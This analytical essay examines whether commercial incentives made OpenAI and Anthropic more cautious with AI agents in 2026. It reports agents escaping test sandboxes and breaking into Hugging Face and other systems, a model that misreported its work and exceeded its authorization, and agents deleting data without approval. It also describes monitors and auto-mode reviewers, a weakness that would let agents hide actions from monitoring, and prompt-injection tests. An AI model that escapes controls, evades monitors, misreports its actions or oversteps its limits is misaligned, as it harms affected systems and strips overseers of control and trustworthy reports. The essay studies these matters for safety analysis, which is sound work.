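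In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They also broke into four services OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems.

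Anthropic described the causes a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The tests ran in another company's environment, where a mistake had left the internet connection open. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

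### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let work resume case by case under tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets.

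| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| About 20 September | Paused training, testing and internal use with tools for its most capable models |
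| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 23 October | Announced that training had resumed |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause. One was the break-in, and the other was evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be able to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety rules classify this capability as "Critical" and require stronger safeguards for it, so OpenAI might have slowed down even if its agents had never broken into Hugging Face.

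The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI said it restarted training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce the restart until three weeks later, so anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought for most of October that training was still paused.

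During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It also decided to train its most capable models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. This limit has stayed in place since training resumed, so the pause did more than delay training.

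Outsiders still can't be sure how well the repairs work. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

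### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and communicating with users.

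The model had also improved in a way customers would have liked. According to Mint, Jain said it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and described a tradeoff between making a model persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. Buyers would have noticed the persistence within days but been slower to notice false reports, since a user who trusts the agent's account of its work has little reason to check it. A vendor that cared only about what buyers can see would have been tempted to release the model.

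The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision cost OpenAI less than cancelling a whole product would have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI gave up only the extra business from the upgrade.

### What Anthropic paused

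Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped training those models in its higher-risk environments (environments are simulated tasks that models practise on). By 31 August, internal and outside testing had resumed, as had most of the training. Some environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved monitor was ready.

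The tests resumed under stricter rules. In Anthropic's internal tests, a monitor now blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Outside testers must keep the model offline by default, state what it may and may not access, and watch it as it works. Anthropic also tells them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for a way around it.

Anthropic took what look like its most commercially costly steps months before it found the break-ins. In April it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It did this because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Most teams had met their targets for returning to normal work by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of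 engineers as part of the response to the break-ins.

Separately, Anthropic spent about a month in the spring repairing its training environments and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as scoring rules that a model could cheat. It later trained a model on 80 flawed environments to test how much such problems matter. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The spring repairs are therefore a plausible form of model restraint, although they did not prevent the break-ins Anthropic reported in July.

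A vendor can take costly precautions before a public failure and still miss the area where the failure happens. Anthropic admits that its spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

### What carried on

OpenAI acknowledged that the August pause "did not halt all research", and Fortune reported that work on customer products also continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap".

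OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new safeguard, a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions while the model works for customers and stops actions that look unauthorized. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues. For developers using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

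The monitor involves the user only when something looks wrong, which comes close to calibrated asking. Unlike either pause, it is also a restriction that customers can notice. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Those changes would weaken the protection only if the monitor also began to miss unauthorized actions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancelled model was due in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. It was the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI expanded monitoring and tightened filters in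 response.

Despite the incidents, OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by the time of the November release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had postponed its stock-market listing until the following year, but Bloomberg doesn't link the postponement to safety.

### Whether buyers drove the response

Neither company's account of its pauses mentions customers leaving or threatening to leave, but this is weak evidence that none did, because companies seldom advertise lost business. The companies' safeguards before the break-ins are more informative. Both companies had stronger safeguards where customers used the models than where a failure would harm outsiders. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and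 Anthropic's released models had protections that the models in its tests lacked.

Testers have to stop a model from refusing if they want to measure how well it can attack a system, which is a legitimate reason for part of this gap. They could still have watched the model as it worked, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. The theory of third-party harm predicts this shortfall in monitoring.

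Buyers more plausibly influenced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because its faults would have affected them directly. Rai reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. OpenAI cancelled the model before any customer could complain about it, as Klein and Leffler would expect of a company protecting its future sales. A company worried about accidents would do the same, so we can't tell the two motives apart from the cancellation alone.

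OpenAI evidently thinks buyers care about restraint, since it uses restraint as a selling point. *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model OpenAI's "most aligned", meaning that it best follows what users intend, and says they can delegate with greater confidence. It supports this with a test based on the break-in at Hugging Face. In that test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

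The sales pitch for Astra is that its restraint lets customers supervise it less. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that fans were delighted by how little human intervention Astra needed, while safety experts worried that it revealed less of its reasoning. There is also some reason to doubt its restraint, since Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Few customers could work out which result better predicts what the agent will do in their own systems, so vendors may win business more reliably by claiming restraint than by building restrained agents.

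### Governments, employees and rivals

Governments were among the organisations affected, and unlike most third parties, they can impose rules. An OpenAI model accessed an Australian health database, and agents collecting data on US federal websites went beyond their tasks. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that the reports about federal websites came out shortly before the September pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that scrutiny of the leading AI companies was already growing in August.

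Fear of regulation may therefore have influenced how widely OpenAI paused in September and how much it disclosed. It explains the first halt in July less well, because OpenAI imposed that one immediately after the break-in. OpenAI also asked for stricter requirements itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers of the most capable models should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement-learning run. The proposal may reflect political pressure as well as conviction, since a company that expects rules has reason to help write them.

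Many of Anthropic's staff and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development, a broader request than a pause at their own company. In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, joined calls for a slower pace. The letter may have helped make that position easier to take in public. It is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic stopped its tests, because the company had just learned that its models had entered real systems.

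Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed them both toward caution and away from it. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and find the three break-ins, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for longer. But the two companies were also competing for business customers. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI advertised it as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one test at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic itself argues that the industry needs a verifiable way to coordinate its pace and guard against a race to the bottom, which suggests that customers don't already reward the slower company.

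The companies' own fear of something worse best explains the September pause. The agent had reached a public chatbot, a minor intrusion compared with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own monitoring had caught it, and customers had lost nothing. Yet OpenAI stopped training, testing and internal use with tools across its most capable models. If an agent could get around one of the new barriers two months after the July break-in, OpenAI had good reason to doubt the others.

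### Costly restraint or a short delay

OpenAI's caution required money as well as time. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, and it estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It accepted these costs while competing for business customers, and it gave up an upgrade it could have sold. Some of the caution continued through the next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, when training was still offline and OpenAI had expanded its monitoring again.

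There is a case that the break-ins delayed the vendors only briefly. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, although OpenAI held its largest run for longer. Between the pauses, OpenAI released the most capable model it had sold, and within seven weeks of cancelling an upgrade it released a better and cheaper one. Both companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI's products kept moving towards longer tasks with less supervision, where a failure of restraint does the most damage.

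Both descriptions are accurate, because they concern different forms of caution. Restraint over releases was brief, and OpenAI largely made up the lost time. Access limits and monitoring have lasted longer, probably because they let a company keep building more capable agents. The offline rule will be harder to maintain, since agents that browse the web for customers may eventually need to train on the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI will keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not described those safeguards.

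## What approval settings, safety tests and usage records show

In October 2025, Claude Code asked users for approval before nearly every action that could change something. A year later, the default on individual and team plans was for a second AI model to review those actions instead. OpenAI had put tighter access limits on Codex early on, but it too added an automatic reviewer. Whether either vendor became more cautious depends largely on how well these reviewers replace the approval prompts.

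### What took the place of approval prompts

Under Claude Code's old default, only a few harmless commands, such as those that display a file, ran without approval. The optional sandbox that Anthropic added in October 2025 confines the agent to chosen folders and internet addresses. Commands that stay within those limits run without approval, and the user is notified of any attempt to go beyond them. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%.

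If Ruth's agent only edited files, she could sandbox it to one folder and leave the settings alone. But it also needs her database, and once she permits that connection, the sandbox no longer protects the customer table from the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

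Anthropic built auto mode mainly for users who were tired of both prompts and sandbox settings and could switch off every check with a single flag. It first offered the mode to Team customers as a research preview, then made it the default in August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team customers for the reviewer's extra computing, which removed one reason to turn it off.

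The August announcement came eight days after Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins. The company had already spent several months testing auto mode, so the timing may be less careless than it looks. Anthropic evidently did not consider the break-ins reason enough to keep asking users for approval.

Codex relied more on access limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the version that runs on a user's own computer works in a sandbox by default, with no network access and no permission to edit files outside the project. If a command fails there, the user can approve running it without the sandbox. In Claude Code, users had to turn the sandbox on. The LessWrong essay *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* calls it odd but wise that OpenAI restricted its agent more than Anthropic did.

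OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no internet access. Users told the company that they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. OpenAI now lets them allow access for each project, either to listed sites or to the whole internet. These customers pressed for less caution and got part of what they wanted, since access is still off by default. Their request was reasonable, because an agent that can't download a missing software package may not be able to finish the job.

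| When | Product | Change | Effect on approval prompts | What took their place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Code | Optional sandbox | Down 84% in Anthropic's own use | Access limits |
| February 2026 | Codex | New instructions telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user | More questions in that situation | Nothing, as this added asking |
| By May 2026 | Claude Code | Optional auto mode | Down | Automatic reviewer |
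| By July 2026 | Codex | "Auto-review" mode | Down for users of the mode | Automatic reviewer |
| August 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode by default on individual and team plans | Down | Automatic reviewer |
| October 2026 | Most other Claude apps | Auto mode by default on individual and team plans | Down | Automatic reviewer |

Only one change makes the agent ask more often, and it applies when the agent might overwrite someone's work, which is when a well-calibrated agent would ask. The other changes removed questions about both harmless and risky actions, so protection against the risky ones now depends on the sandbox and the reviewer.

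### How often users said yes

Anthropic bases its case for replacing permission prompts on how users responded to them. Users approved about 93% of requests when the company built auto mode, and 97% in the figures it published in August 2026. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But when Claude showed users a plan for a whole task, they rejected it 39% of the time.

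People evidently read some of an agent's questions. Asking them about plans may use their attention better than asking about commands. A plan is longer than a command, but it is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms the user cares about. One answer also covers many steps. Asking about the plan would still not have saved Ruth's customer table if the plan had said only that the agent would merge duplicate accounts.

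Many users had already limited or turned off approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Gusto, a customer Anthropic describes, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

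The new default gave these users more protection, because Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code and sends those commands to the reviewer. Users who had been reading every request lost some protection in the same change.

Experience also changes how people supervise an agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users of Claude Code let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, puts the second figure above 50%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

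These two trends are consistent, because a user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing, while a user who auto-approves has to watch and interrupt. Watching is practical for a turn of about 45 seconds, the median in the study, but much less so when an agent works for hours, a use Anthropic now promotes.

The company interprets the rise in auto-approval as a gradual build-up of trust, though it adds that some users may have been changing a default they never liked. Comparing new and experienced users can also mislead, because the experienced group excludes people who quit, such as anyone who lost a database in the first week and cancelled.

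The approval figures also cannot show whether auto-approving leads to more deletions. People may auto-approve mainly when they are working on a prototype or have good backups. If so, they could report fewer losses than people who approve each step, even if auto-approving made every task riskier.

### How an automatic reviewer decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to the reviewer. Tools that just read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project folder. The rationale is that users can inspect these edits through version control, but they can recover their earlier work only if they have saved a recent version. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewer.

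The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, it reviews the action again, reasoning through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so users rarely wait for the slower one.

Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands, but withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead it to approve a bad command. Anthropic also withholds the web pages and files that the agent has read, since an attacker could plant instructions in them. This leaves the reviewer with less information. If the agent names a job to cancel, for example, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

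From this material, the reviewer judges what the command would do and whether the user authorized it. A command is not authorized just because it would help with the task. A user who tells the agent to "clean up old branches" has not authorized it to delete branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, releases to a live product, disabling logs and searching for passwords the user never offered. Anthropic drew several examples from an internal log of its own agents' misbehavior, which includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database. In another example, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent found a token in much the same way and used it, but it was running in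 Cursor, where Claude Code's reviewer does not operate. Safeguards that Anthropic builds into its own product do not necessarily protect people who use the same model through another vendor.

When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer approach. The agent may also ask the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run instead.

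Auto mode adds a third option to acting and asking, which is to refuse the action and try something else. This inconveniences the user little if a safer route exists. It suits Ruth's case well because her agent could copy the customer table before emptying it, without asking her anything.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

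The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the unwanted actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. By adding the second check, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false alarms. Users will notice the drop in false alarms much more than the additional misses, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

The earlier worked example, with ten risky actions in 1,000 and a $20,000 loss from an error, helps illustrate these rates. Suppose a false alarm costs the user $1, the same as a question.

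| Safeguard | Questions or false alarms | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Asking before the ten risky actions, if the user catches 70% of errors | $10 | $600 | $610 |
| Asking before the ten risky actions, if the user catches 17% of errors | $10 | $1,660 | $1,670 |
| The reviewer with both checks | $4 | $340 | $344 |
| The reviewer's quick check alone | $85 | $132 | $217 |

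On these numbers, the reviewer does better than even an attentive user. The quick check alone does even better, unless a false alarm costs more than about $2.57. For a user whose worst error would cost $2,000, that threshold falls to 26 cents, so the second check is more likely to be worth having. Anthropic ships the same design to both kinds of user. The example assumes that the reviewer catches deletions of live data as often as it catches other unwanted actions, and Anthropic's 52 cases are too few to test that.

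In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a batch of code changes, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite outweighed its benefits. They describe auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who approve each action carefully.

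Few people seem to keep checking approval prompts carefully for long. Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session (the figure in the table above) and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

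Ruth would probably check a command more carefully if it affected her own customers. But she would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to match the reviewer, and the 97% approval rate among real users gives little reason to expect that.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, a model graded the harm, and the sample excluded unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be lower there even if auto mode were no safer.

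Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer against artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic improved this safeguard in response to test failures rather than a customer's loss.

Anthropic still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is sound advice, but the default setting doesn't enforce it. A user who reads only the notice about the new mode may reasonably think the reviewer makes their own checks unnecessary.

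### Tests of whether the model holds back

Sandboxes and reviewers stop actions that a model has already chosen. OpenAI also tests whether its models choose destructive actions in the first place.

OpenAI had seen that Codex was more likely to attempt something destructive when a user edited files the agent was working on. In training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI simulated a user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It then built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. In the February 2026 system card, OpenAI gives this behavior as the reason for the work and mentions no customer's loss.

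OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long piece of work while leaving the user's intact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on both tests for four models.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 9% | 18% |
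| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 52% | 57% |

The LessWrong essay gives a score of 66% on the first test for an even earlier model. Its author welcomes the improvement but notes that a model scoring 88% still fails in 12% of cases. OpenAI designed these difficult cases to provoke mistakes, so agents should fail much less often in ordinary use.

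A single test score can misrepresent how careful a model is. GPT-5.3-Codex looked like one of the more careful models on the test that matched its new training, but it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases when it had to undo its own changes. OpenAI later trained its models on the undoing task too, and the scores rose.

OpenAI's next models scored lower on avoiding overwrites. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 83%, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had scored 90% in April, and OpenAI warns that results vary between versions. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, scored 73%. OpenAI had previously given its models extra written instructions to be careful. For GPT-5.6, it stopped relying on those instructions and trained the models to avoid overwriting while working more independently.

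A model could score perfectly on avoidance by doing nothing, so OpenAI also counts how often a model finishes the task correctly without overwriting anything. GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol both did this in 44% of cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse when the work went wrong.

OpenAI found a similar change when it simulated how the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would behave in its employees' coding work. The model more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one real case inside the company, a user told the model to delete three named virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down their running processes and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

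OpenAI described the absolute rates as low, advised users to supervise long coding runs, and released the model eleven weeks after the widely covered PocketOS deletion. This fits the race-to-the-bottom argument fairly well, because few buyers could detect so small a rise in destructive mistakes. But OpenAI published the worse score itself, which a company trying to hide the problem would not have done.

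OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's next flagship, received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to lose data or get around controls in realistic office and browsing tasks. This time, the company based one of its tests on an incident, the Hugging Face break-in.

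Some of the improvement probably came from work done before the break-in. OpenAI attributes the gains partly to changes in the data for pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, and there was little time to redo that stage between the break-in in July and Astra's release at the start of September. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. One reason is that a model may recognize when it is being tested.

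Scores on OpenAI's tests of whether its models ask before acting have barely changed over the same period. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, its flagship models scored at least 98% for asking before financial transactions, and between 91% and 94% for confirmations in general. Since GPT-5.4, developers building on the models have been able to set their own rules for when the agent must ask, within OpenAI's limits. OpenAI also measures how often a model asks for confirmation unnecessarily and treats that as a fault, so it tracks both asking too little and asking too much.

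Anthropic's published tests suggest progress too. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a destructive rate of 18% to 25% in simulated Claude Code work, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. Testers supplied the opening of each model's output, which can push a model towards bad behavior, so the rates are a poor guide to normal use. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, so most customers could not buy it.

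### What a buyer can check

Before paying for an agent, Ruth can find out which mode it starts in, whether a sandbox is on by default and whether the agent can reach the internet. The documentation usually covers these points, and she can confirm them by trying the agent on a copy of her project. If the vendor names the underlying model, she can also look up its test results.

OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 18% to 25% can't be used to compare the vendors, because each company designs its own tests, and these measure different behavior under different conditions. Neither figure predicts how many databases an agent will delete per million tasks, and the vendors' cards and announcements do not give such a rate.

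Comparisons across vendors exist, but buyers need to check who paid for them. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack each vendor's agent. None of the 720 attempts on each Claude model in auto mode succeeded, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's reviewer. Claude's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even with every check switched off, so most of the gap comes from the models rather than the reviewers. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures. The test covered deliberate attacks, not mistakes such as an agent emptying the wrong database table.

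The 2025 AI Agent Index, which is broader and more independent, examined 30 agents and found that most developers share little information about safety or how they test for it. It describes agents as they were before Claude Code's default changed and OpenAI's avoidance score fell, so a buyer in late 2026 also needs newer documents.

Uneven disclosure also makes the more open companies easier to criticize. OpenAI published results showing that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic reported that Claude Code's reviewer missed 17% of unwanted actions. A vendor that publishes nothing may have a worse record, but buyers can't see it. If buyers punish bad published results and overlook missing ones, vendors will have a reason to publish less.

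## How people respond to an agent's errors and questions

The argument that the market pushes vendors toward caution depends on how users react to an agent's mistakes and questions. Experiments give good evidence that people are less willing to use a machine after seeing it make a mistake. There is much less evidence that they would choose an agent because it asks good questions.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

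*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students.

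The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But those who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's. Participants' own errors were larger, but seeing them did not significantly reduce their confidence in their own forecasts.

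The model had a bigger advantage in two later experiments, in which participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to bet on it. The larger experiment had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, Dietvorst and colleagues found that 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had. A vendor whose agent makes visible mistakes might similarly lose some customers but keep most of them.

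The size of the effect is uncertain. The team ran the larger airline experiment partly because earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results. In the smaller experiment, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model beat them. Participants also chose between a model and a person, usually themselves, which resembles Ruth's choice between using an agent and writing the script herself, but not her choice between two agents. A poor forecast also does much less harm than an empty customer table.

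Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They accept that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err, and cite a 2002 study with the same result. Both findings can hold if people start with high expectations of algorithms. In the admissions experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. A vendor that advertises a nearly flawless agent may therefore lose more trust when the agent fails.

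Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. A vendor can therefore protect its reputation by preventing mistakes or by making them harder to notice. Even good questions may make users trust a careful agent less. If Ruth's agent stops to ask whether it should delete 1,240 customer records, she learns that it was about to do something dangerous. She might then trust it less than an agent that never showed her a near miss. The experiments didn't test this, but it is a plausible reason to doubt that users reward calibrated asking.

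A question also gives the user some control, which may have the opposite effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Approval prompts might similarly help a vendor keep customers after a failure. But if a little control is enough, a vendor could reassure people with prompts that catch few mistakes. In Anthropic's study, most paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

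### When a rival's agent fails

People may also hold one company's failure against another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in public services, such as benefit allocation and law enforcement. They found that people generalized an AI system's failure more broadly than a human's. They argue that this is because people see AI systems as an outgroup whose members are much alike, but see more variety among humans.

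A careful vendor could lose customers when a careless rival fails. Suppose 1,000 customers leave the rival. If 700 of them switch to the careful vendor and none of its own customers leave, it gains 700. But if people think all agents are alike, perhaps only 300 switch, the other 700 give up on agents, and 400 of the careful vendor's own customers leave too, so it loses 100 overall.

When customers think all agents are the same, a careful vendor has reason to point out a difference they can check, such as its agent having no password for the live database. A general claim to be safer is less likely to persuade them. The vendor also has reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, as the theory of shared reputation predicts.

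The effect may be weaker among programmers than in these studies, because many programmers have tried several agents, whereas a citizen usually deals with one benefits office and knows little about its software. Programmers evidently distinguish between vendors. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 75% of respondents used Anthropic's models and 74% used OpenAI's, but 49% wanted to use Anthropic's in 2027, compared with 32% for OpenAI's. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reports these figures and dates the survey to June through August, when both companies' models broke into outside systems or the companies disclosed that they had. The figures don't show whether safety influenced anyone's preference.

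### Coding agents that question a simulated user

Researchers often test clarifying questions by having a second AI model play the user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real software problems and used a language model to remove details such as code snippets and error messages. The simulated user had the full description and answered only from it. The study compared agents' performance with the full description, with the shortened one, and with the shortened one plus a chance to ask questions.

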